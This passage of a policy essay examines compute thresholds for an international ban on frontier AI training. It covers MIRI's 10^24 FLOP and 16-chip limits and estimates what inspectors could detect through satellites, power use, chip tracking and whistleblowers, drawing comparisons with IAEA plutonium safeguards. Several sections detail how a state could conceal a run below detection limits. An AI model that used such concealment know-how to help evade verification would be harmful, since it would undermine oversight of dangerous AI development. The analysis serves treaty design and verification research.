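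The calculation also assumes that the violator obeys the hardware rule. A government that hides both the run and a few hundred H100s can finish in about 100 days, as it could under Miotti and Wasil's cap. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities, overseen by the coalition's inspectors, to find the smaller clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting and police work. They concede that this may not be enough if a country undermines its own search, in which case they would rely on foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections. MIRI's explanation of the thresholds gives no probability that either would find a cluster of a given size.

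Difficulty of detection did influence the 16-chip figure. Scher and colleagues say they chose it partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible and partly because few individuals own that many chips. But the safety argument favors a lower limit. The annotated draft on the book's website notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to come down, perhaps to 8.

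The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, one of MIRI's own precedents, left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. MIRI instead based its ban on the danger and left verification methods to improve later.

### The revised definition of a cluster

In April 2026 MIRI changed the hardware rule. The original wording counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast links between them or worked together on a task, so it already banned training one model across many small, separate sites. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that this ban was not necessarily enforceable. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

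The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This prevents a violator from choosing chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on scattered hardware and requires five times as many sites. More sites mean more technicians who might report the operation.

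The post says this closes the loophole. But according to MIRI's later summary of a paper by Robi Rahman, Rahman's simulations suggest that hardware below the registration limit can still produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold. The cost would be unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build frontier AI. The paper therefore calls for chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. The simulations extrapolate published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the costs could be higher or lower than estimated.

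### Objections in public comments

When the team posted its explanation online, one commenter compared the 10^24 ban with the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 in California's SB 53. The commenter expected critics to say there is no need to ban models that current law doesn't even treat as frontier. But they also suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety, and thought that governments' recent retreats from their own rules might strengthen the case for a stricter halt. MIRI agreed about political feasibility and said it had focused on the safety analysis, which it hoped current regulators could use too.

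The exchange supports MIRI on one point: the European and American thresholds aren't based on findings about danger, so a treaty can set a different threshold without contradicting any. But MIRI's analysis doesn't establish how much compute makes training dangerous either, and a less cautious government could accept every fact it cites and still choose 10^25.

Another commenter thought the limit of 16 chips was too low. The commenter calculated that such a cluster would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest existing training runs, of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and pointed out that those runs had caused no catastrophe. The commenter suggested allowing about 64 H100s. A member of the team replied that the disagreement came mostly from the choice of 10^24 FLOP as the limit, and that 8-bit training would double the speed. On the team's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months,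 so the larger allowance would make the ban much easier to evade.

A third objection is that if someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which is about 28 hours of work for one H100 at full speed, no government could realistically enforce a limit that low. The commenter concluded that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing such a limit. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They write that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres won't be enough. At the rate they use, a threefold improvement each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^20 in a little over eight years. They propose restricting the research itself, so the 10^24 ban can last only as long as the harder ban on research holds.

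## What inspectors would see of a hidden 10^25 or 10^26 run

Whatever threshold a treaty sets, inspectors have to find a secret training run through its chips, building, electricity use or staff. Suppose a state agrees to a limit on training and then exceeds it using Nvidia H100s in a single building, running 16-bit arithmetic at 35% of peak speed. Each chip performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.1 × 10^22 in a year.

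### Chips and megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building has to remove, so power is a good guide to what an outsider could notice. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW per chip, which is slightly low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each.

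A state buying chips in 2026 would probably get newer ones than the H100. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Nvidia's B300 accounted for most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, and the H100 for less than a tenth. By the same data, the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and drew over 10 GW, or roughly 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent. Older chips raise that average, so a building with only new chips would probably need less power per H100-equivalent.

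| Training run | Duration | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s (1 kW each) | Power at the 2026 average (0.67 kW each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 days | 330 | 0.33 MW | 0.22 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 year | 92 | 0.09 MW | 0.06 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 days | 3,300 | 3.3 MW | 2.2 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 year | 920 | 0.9 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 days | 33,000 | 33 MW | 22 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 year | 9,200 | 9.2 MW | 6.1 MW |

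The number of chips a state needs depends almost as much on how well it uses them as on how long it can wait. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 58,500 H100s at 20% of peak performance and 19,500 at 60%, the two ends of the range Erben and colleagues give.

Real sites vary around the 2026 average. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska, which uses several generations of Google's own chips, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kW each. That is no more efficient than a building full of H100s. Epoch projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 15 MW and the year-long one about 4 MW.

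### What shows from above

Inspectors can use satellites to look for large data centres without the permission of the state being observed, so satellite images are the obvious place to start. A data centre is recognisable in these images mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examine three sizes of building to find the size at which cooling equipment no longer identifies a data centre.

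A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually gets rid of its 10 MW of heat through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual.

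An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents would normally cool them with air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor units look much like the ordinary air conditioning that 43% of US commercial buildings have, so even a very sharp photograph would not help identify it.

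A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP draws 33 MW, well inside the range where cooling reveals a site. A 10^25 run of the same length draws 3.3 MW, below the size at which cooling towers make economic sense, and the 10^24 run needs only about three containers of chips. A cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would be far smaller. Spread over a year, the 10^26 run needs 9.2 MW if each H100 takes 1 kW and 11 MW if it takes 1.2 kW, so whether it crosses the 10 MW line depends on how the power per chip is rounded.

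Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10 MW threshold largely on a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence of a size limit on detection. Even if the program could find half of all small sites, it would miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP is almost exactly the size of the largest site missed, and the year-long run of 10^26 falls in the untested gap.

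The two researchers warn that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open-source analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't be. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities.

Finding data centres across a country is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten give the share of data centres that the program found but not how often it mistook something else for one. If it made that mistake with one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. They therefore consider satellites most useful as a first filter for sites of 10 MW and above, with other methods used to confirm possible sites.

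### Electricity records and public sources

One such method is to check electricity records, because a data centre draws about the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings don't. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Their average capacity of 75 MW is more than twice what the 100-day run of 10^26 would need.

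There are also many legitimate data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The number above 3.3 MW would fall somewhere between these estimates. Inspectors would need records from electricity companies, which a government hiding its own programme is unlikely to let them share.

Other kinds of sensing add little to a search. Most of a training run's distinctive network traffic stays inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up cooling machinery, but they must be nearby, so they help confirm suspicions about a known site.

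Epoch AI's mapping of large data centres is a practical test of what open sources can do. At launch, its database covered 13 US sites, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put at about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026, the project covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the total, according to *AI data centers*. The remaining 56% isn't necessarily hard to find, since the project concentrates on big sites and nobody has yet looked as hard for the others.

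But most of these companies aren't hiding. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through company announcements, news, existing databases, social media posts, its own earlier research and satellite images. Analysts then estimate each site's power and computing capacity from images, permits and company documents. A defence ministry with a secret cluster would not announce it or apply for a public permit. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch says it may miss obscure sites even among companies, and that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. All the buildings in the table are below 100 MW.

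### A coincidence of units

The American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP happens to be close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The order's drafters wanted a number above every model then on the market, while the 10 MW detection limit comes from the economics of cooling towers and the sizes of the sites in Clymer's sample. If a treaty adopted the 10^26 threshold, inspectors would have some chance of noticing a run of that size.

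If a treaty copied the European threshold of 10^25, inspectors would have to find a building using a third of the lowest power level at which there is evidence that satellites can detect one. If the violator spread the run over a year, the building would use less than a tenth of that level.

A 10 MW building full of H100s, at the limit of what inspectors would detect, could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and 1.1 × 10^26 in a year. At the 2026 average of 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent, it could perform about 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, it could perform 6.8 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26. Because the detection limit is in megawatts, the amount of training that fits beneath it grows as chips become more efficient, even if concealment does not improve.

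Algorithms are improving too, and MIRI assumes a rate of about threefold a year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for a given capability by a factor of 23 in two years. A model that today takes 33 MW for 100 days would then take roughly 1.5 MW, about the size of one of the sites Clymer's program missed. Scher and Thiergart decline to say whether a treaty should monitor sites from 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100s, because the answer depends on trends like these. They do expect the amount of hardware that needs monitoring to grow.

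### When the state is hiding the site

All these figures describe buildings that nobody has tried to hide, but a government breaking a treaty would presumably hide its own. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that once a state conceals its sites, no one can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think concealing 100,000 would be difficult, but stress that the range is very uncertain and has been little researched.

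At the upper end of that range, 100,000 H100s perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and about 10^27 in a year. So inspectors who want reasonable confidence of catching a state that hides its work can expect to find only runs at least three times the American threshold and 30 times the European one, even if the run lasts just 100 days. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both put their bans at 10^27, which is about right for detection on this evidence, although neither seems to have chosen it for that reason.

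Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about individual buildings. They think a nation-state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. The cluster would draw about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. With H100s, it could do 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and 5.5 × 10^25 in a year. A state could therefore break a 10^25 limit at a site they think it could probably hide, but would need nearly two years to reach 10^26 there.

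Dividing a run among several sites, the tactic that led MIRI to revise its definition of a cluster, weakens even that protection. Training over long distances is slower and costlier, but researchers have steadily reduced how much data the chips have to exchange. Scher and Thiergart judge that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford a run that cost 30% more. They conclude that a regime able to find only the largest data centres would be inadequate if training across sites keeps improving.

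The supply of chips limits how large a hidden run could be. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that after further work about a million would remain unaccounted for. If all of these were as fast as an H100 and belonged to one violator, they could do 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. No one thinks a single state has collected them all, but this rough ceiling is about 30 times the American threshold.

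### A known building with an unknown run inside

A state could also train the model in a publicly known data centre. The Omaha site, with 199,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 days at 35% of peak. A run of 10^25 would take 40 hours on the whole site, or 34 days on a twentieth of it. From outside, the building and cooling towers would look the same as on any other day, and electricity use might be much the same too.

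Epoch has unusually good information on this site, including satellite images and regulatory filings, but its page still marks the identification of Google DeepMind as the user as "speculative". In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Epoch says that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

A hidden run would also be hard to detect from electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors who could measure all the energy reaching a data centre could estimate how many operations it performed, but that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. At Omaha, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take less than half a percent of a year's computing. To notice it from the meter alone, inspectors would need readings more accurate than that and an equally accurate record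 of everything else the site did.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat hidden buildings as only part of the problem. Under their scheme, inspectors have to establish that a state has described its declared computing accurately, that this declared work follows the rules, that its known clusters have done nothing undeclared, and that it has no hidden clusters. A violator will target the check it is least likely to fail, so the regime is roughly as good as its weakest check. A state might also split a run between a hidden cluster and a known one, staying under the limit in each. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

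They define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months, and don't claim that their methods would catch anything smaller. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s only just qualifies. Spread over a year, the same run would need only 920 chips and would fall outside the definition, as would every 10^24 run in the table.

### What inspectors learn inside

Inspectors with access to a building can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the state's declaration and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. This kind of counting has precedents. Wasil and colleagues note that the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors counted warheads and checked bombers.

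But counting the chips shows only what a site could do. To establish what it did, Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors would need chips that log their own activity. MIRI, summarising Scher and Thiergart's paper, adds that inspectors could re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware both sides trust, and could limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast links. Inspectors would then add up the verified work and check whether enough chip time was left over for a violation. At a site like Omaha, they could not exclude a run of 10^25 if half a percent of the year's chip time were unaccounted for.

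*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another way to check a known site. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would record a hash of all the data passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any code and have a secure facility check it without revealing its contents to the auditor. The aim is to stop a state from getting the results of undisclosed work out through the monitored cables. This could make a secret run at a declared site much less useful, but it wouldn't help inspectors find a site they don't know about.

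A forum post, *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, argues that verification doesn't need this much technology. Human inspectors would be enough, because refusing them access is itself a signal. States treat uranium enrichment plants this way. The plants are very hard to hide, and if a government turns inspectors away, other states apply pressure and may even destroy the plant. The post argues that rivals needn't know what a closed data centre is for, since "the very fact that they're not revealing it is a justification for sabotage".

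This works only for sites that someone has already found. A 33 MW building might be conspicuous enough for the comparison with an enrichment plant to hold, but a 3.3 MW one probably isn't. A state with nothing to hide about AI might also refuse entry to many of its buildings. Scher and Thiergart point out that some medium and large data centres run governments' classified networks, and that more than 80% of data centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Attacking a building because a state refused entry would be a grave step.

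### Following the chips

Because of these difficulties, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories in the world make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new chips at the factory and track them to their destination. Customs records help too. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for countries that import far more AI hardware than their declared data centres need, which could point inspectors to a hidden cluster before anyone finds the building.

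New chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart warn that a well-resourced state might extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself and then fake its location, so chipmakers would have to improve security first. Most chips already in use lack such features. If states controlled every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, so inspectors would have to find hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

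The records would have to be very good, however. The 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 0.17% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's count, if all are as fast as an H100. The 10^25 run needs 0.017%, or one chip in 6,000. Even an audit that accounted for 99.9% of the world's chips, which would be extraordinary, would leave about 20,000 missing, enough for about six simultaneous runs of 10^25. Chip records are therefore much better at ruling out a hidden stock of a million chips than one of three thousand.

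### People who know

Some evidence of a training run, such as the number of people involved, doesn't shrink with the building's power supply. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4 (excluding staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. GPT-4's training used about twice the European threshold, and its cluster might be hard to pick out from orbit, but hundreds of people knew about the project, and more must have built and maintained the data centre. A secret project could copy published methods and manage with fewer people, but it would still need engineers, technicians and suppliers.

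Anyone who knows about a hidden run might reveal it. Baker and colleagues list six main verification methods: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, national intelligence, security features built into chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. They class satellite images as a supplement. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but the technical ones need further research before they would be hard for a determined state to evade.

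No one knows how well these methods would work. A state can restrict a secret project to a small, carefully vetted group and watch them closely, and AI systems that do more of the engineering could make the group even smaller. Financial rewards have persuaded corporate insiders to come forward. A US programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case against Merrill Lynch in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million. But someone who exposes their own government's secret project might need protection abroad more than money. They might also have no safe way to contact an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews, which would let an engineer meet inspectors without having to ask.

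Intelligence agencies can look for the same people without the state's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. The first lead on a 3.3 MW building would probably come from a person or a shipping record, and a satellite image would mainly help to check the address.

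## Whether a reporting threshold can serve as a detection target

Nuclear inspectors already work with explicit detection targets, which show what a treaty on AI training would have to specify. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert material from reactors and fuel plants to make bombs. Its standard agreement with these states aims for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection, but doesn't put numbers on these terms. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group of technical experts worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 proposed numbers for an amount of material, a deadline, a probability of detection and a rate of false alarms. The group proposed them as provisional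 guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium that a state would have to enrich further. These figures are larger than the mass a chain reaction needs because they allow for material lost in manufacturing.

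The deadline depends on how much work remains after a diversion. Assuming the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb, the IAEA estimates that the state needs 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into finished components, 1 to 3 months if the plutonium is still in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it starts from low-enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets corresponding detection goals of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

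According to the 2001 edition, inspectors planning how many items to measure aim for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the check, and usually accept a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The 2022 edition describes a more tailored approach, in which the agency works out how a particular state could obtain a bomb's worth of material and sets a performance target for each route. A target might be a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period.

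States account for much smaller amounts than these. They first declare all the material the agreement covers, then report changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. Many rules use a unit called the effective kilogram, which is 1 kg for plutonium and about 1.2 kg for uranium enriched to 90%. A site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a facility, and a state must give notice before exporting more than that. Shipments to the same country within three months count together, so a state can't avoid giving notice by splitting them. For plutonium, the duty to notify therefore begins at an eighth of the amount inspectors aim to detect. Diverting any amount to a weapon, even a few grams, would break the agreement.

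### The dispute over the nuclear figures

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, call the agency's quantities technically indefensible. Writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, they trace the figures to a 1967 United Nations document. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimate that 3 kg in the same design would still have yielded 1,000 tons, and report that American tests in 1951 yielded about as much with 1 to 2 kg. They want the agency to lower its figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

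They report that the agency said its figures concern a state's first bomb and that only the nuclear-weapon states have the techniques to use much less material. They answer that American designers had those techniques by the early 1950s and that much of the information has since become public. The agency's 2022 glossary still gives 8 kg.

They also object to the reasoning behind the figure. A state can take material from more than one site, so they would set the amount inspectors look for well below what one bomb requires. Adding an allowance for manufacturing losses raises the figure instead.

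Cost explains part of the resistance to lower figures. Cochran and Paine describe a small fuel plant where about 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment and can be measured only to within 10%. After five years, 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to one significant quantity. If a significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the agency would have to ask the plant to shut down for cleaning. Cochran and Paine report that budget shortfalls and the inability of some plants to meet even the existing standard were among the reasons given for keeping the old figures.

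In his later paper, Cochran criticises the deadlines too. A goal of one month is longer than the 7 to 10 days a state would need to turn metal into components, yet too short for diplomacy to stop the state. He adds that a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, could lose a significant quantity in about a month without inspectors noticing, because the loss would fall within normal measurement error. Inspections are also less frequent than the goals imply.

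Because the agency has published an explicit target amount and its justification, others can criticize the target, as Cochran and Paine do when they argue that the amount is eight times too high.

### The same elements for 10^25 and 10^26

Neither national compute threshold came with a comparable set of numbers, because neither was meant to guide a search.

| | IAEA, for separated plutonium | EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | US order of 2023, 10^26 FLOP |
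|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the amount | One bomb, with manufacturing losses | The most advanced models | Above every model then on the market |
| Deadline | One month for inspectors to detect a diversion | Two weeks for the developer to notify | Quarterly reports by the developer, under the draft rule |
| Probability of detection | 90% or 20% for checks of accounts | None | None |
| False alarms | 5% or less | None | None |
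| Duties on smaller amounts | Accounts of all material, and notice of exports above 1 kg | Documentation for general-purpose models, from about 10^23 FLOP | Reports on biological models, from 10^23 FLOP |

The most important difference is what the amount is based on. A bomb made with 8 kg of plutonium certainly works, and engineers can argue about whether 3 kg is enough. Nobody has an equivalent result for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The dispute over plutonium covers a factor of eight, while the proposed bans on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

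A detection deadline is also harder to set for a training run than for plutonium. The agency can estimate the time between a diversion of plutonium and a finished component, but the length of a training run depends on how many chips the violator has. At 35% of peak speed, 3,300 H100s need 100 days for 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 of them need a little over three days. Inspectors therefore have the least time to detect runs on the largest clusters, although those clusters are also the easiest to find. Detecting a run only after it finishes would be much less useful, because the state could then copy the model to another building in hours.

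The probability of detection matters more for slow runs. Suppose inspectors check a country every month, with an independent 20% chance each time of finding a hidden site. They have a 49% chance of finding it over 100 days, in which they make three checks, and a 93% chance over a year. The assumption of independence is generous, though, since a site hidden well enough to escape one check will probably escape the next for the same reason.

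If inspectors applied the agency's 5% tolerance for false alarms to each of the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, they would investigate about 17 to 66 innocent sites in every round. A treaty that lets states attack suspected sites would need a much lower rate, or a further check before anyone acts.

### Heim and Koessler's initial filter

The best-developed defence of compute thresholds concerns their use in regulating companies. Heim and Koessler divide the regulator's task into choosing the risks to address, the models that could pose them, a metric, a threshold and the requirements that apply above it. They argue that the less accurately a metric tracks risk, the lighter the requirements it triggers should be. Compute is easy to measure but tracks risk poorly, so a compute threshold should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the authorities or testing the model.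 The test results should then determine any heavier requirements.

Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. In ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and assesses the risk thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Crossing either threshold does not prove that anyone has done harm.

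From this they conclude that, other things being equal, "the stricter the requirements, the higher and therefore more exclusive the threshold should be". Only inexpensive duties should apply to many models. They have reservations about deciding safety measures by compute alone, but make an exception if the threshold is high enough to affect only a handful of well-resourced companies. A threshold below the frontier would give society a large "margin of safety", but they consider it the level most likely to burden developers of harmless models.

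A ban is the strictest requirement, so the rule that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds suggests a very high one. MIRI, which doesn't know where the danger begins, set the threshold for its proposed ban well below the frontier, at 10^24 FLOP. The two positions differ because the harm from a misplaced threshold differs. In a reporting law, setting the threshold too low or too high does fairly little harm. No second test follows a ban intended to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, so its drafters worry most about setting the threshold too high.

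Suppose a government thinks the point at which models become dangerous is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold bands between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 leaves a 40% chance that a dangerous model is legal, and a ban at 10^26 leaves a 20% chance. The government has to weigh that 20-point reduction against the usefulness of models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's rule doesn't settle this choice because it applies only when other things are equal, and they are not equal when the harm is irreversible.

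Under Heim and Koessler's filter, a developer who crosses the threshold tests the model and can drop precautions if it turns out to be safe. A ban on training prevents that test, so evidence that the ban is unnecessary has to come from smaller models or theory.

Later work on treaties doesn't always preserve this distinction. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Heim and Koessler when they define the threshold, but in their definition, crossing it makes a violation possible and isn't just a reason to look more closely at a model.

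### The case against reuse

Neither national threshold came from a finding about danger, and both reflected the frontier of late 2023. A treaty that copied one would give inspectors a target based on the industry of three years ago. This problem is most serious for a treaty that bans dangerous models, because inspectors would need to estimate what a hidden model could do.

This is less of a problem for a treaty whose only aim is mutual warning. An essay in War on the Rocks describes an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and prohibit undeclared ones, but neither promises to stop developing AI. A rival's run is surprising if it is large compared with known runs, so a threshold based on the current frontier is appropriate. The agreement resembles a reporting law between governments. But the essay points out that a state would have little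 reason to join if it expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting and decisive advantage.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because the same capability takes less compute. At the threefold yearly rate MIRI uses, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 three years later, which about 120 H100s could do in 100 days. At that rate, a compute threshold would be off by a factor of eight in less than two years, as large an error as Cochran and Paine see in the IAEA's figure. The IAEA could leave its quantities unchanged for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change, even if bomb designs improve.

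Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic improvement as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, since society may get better at withstanding attacks and AI may help defenders. That reasoning fits harms that criminals cause with widely available models, but it is less reassuring about a secret state programme, because defenders wouldn't know what to prepare for.

Post-training also weakens a compute threshold as a detection target. Heim and Koessler estimate that post-training with about 1% of the pre-training compute can improve a model as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by five to twenty. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Suppose a state downloads Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published, and post-trains it with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute. The run needs only about 130 H100s for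 100 days and is below both national thresholds. If the gain were fivefold, the result would match a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The real gain would be smaller, since Meta did some post-training on the version it released.

Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training, which would lower the European figure to 10^24. They wrote in 2024 that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Even if they were right, a fine-tuned frontier model would still be a problem for a treaty that counts only large training runs.

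Falling compute requirements and post-training would undermine a scientifically derived threshold as much as a borrowed one, so they are reasons to revise any threshold often. The objections specific to borrowing are where the numbers came from and the difference between a company and a state.

A company that plans to sell its model has little reason to hide the training run, but a state may want a model because others don't know about it. European law excludes military and national-security uses, so its threshold has never had to work against a state that hides its training. A regulator of companies can also concentrate on the few firms that train the largest models, most of which announce them, while Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its run over many sites.

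### What a borrowed number offers

The strongest practical argument for reusing a reporting threshold is that the laws already contain definitions. Negotiators could copy the Commission's counting rules and fix their known gaps, such as leaving out the parent model's compute in distillation. But those rules work just as well for 10^24 as for 10^25, so negotiators could use them with whatever threshold they chose.

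Officials and companies also know the numbers already, which helps in negotiations because nobody has to explain them. Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a Chinese AI law used training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical AI", so the measure would be familiar in Beijing too. However, agreeing on a familiar number does not affect what inspectors can find or what a model can do.

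Domestic reports could feed international checks, as they do at the IAEA. Each state under a comprehensive agreement must run its own system of accounts, and inspectors compare those accounts with what they measure. According to the IAEA, information from states and from its own inspections makes up the great majority of what it uses. Scher and Thiergart expect many verification methods to work for both national and international rules. If companies already report runs above 10^25, a treaty body can ask for the same reports and check them against chip records. In the reference case in War on the Rocks, national law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would compare with chip inventories.

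This is a good argument for a common declaration threshold. Such a threshold does little to detect hidden runs directly, since a government hiding a run wouldn't report it. It helps indirectly, because the more chips inspectors can account for through declarations, the fewer they have to search for. The United States has no federal reports to contribute, because Trump revoked the order that required them.

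Koopmanschap and Barten point out that lower limits also cost more to enforce, because more actors can break the rule. That favours keeping the existing figures over adopting MIRI's. The number of declared models matters as well. In April 2025, about 28 models were already between the two national thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. If that is right, at least 109 will be above 10^25 by then.

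If the threshold stayed fixed, a regime that had to check every declared run would have more work each year. Raising the threshold to keep the workload steady is reasonable for a reporting law. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest run so far. That might work in a treaty meant to give warning, but a ban whose threshold rose with the frontier would permit whatever the leading developer did next.

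The remaining argument is that nobody has a better-founded figure. MIRI admits in its explanation that it is guessing. Scher and Thiergart chose a training-compute threshold as one of the goals to verify, partly because compute can stand in for risk and partly because policymakers were already using it. They would prefer to restrict development on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they consider the science too immature.

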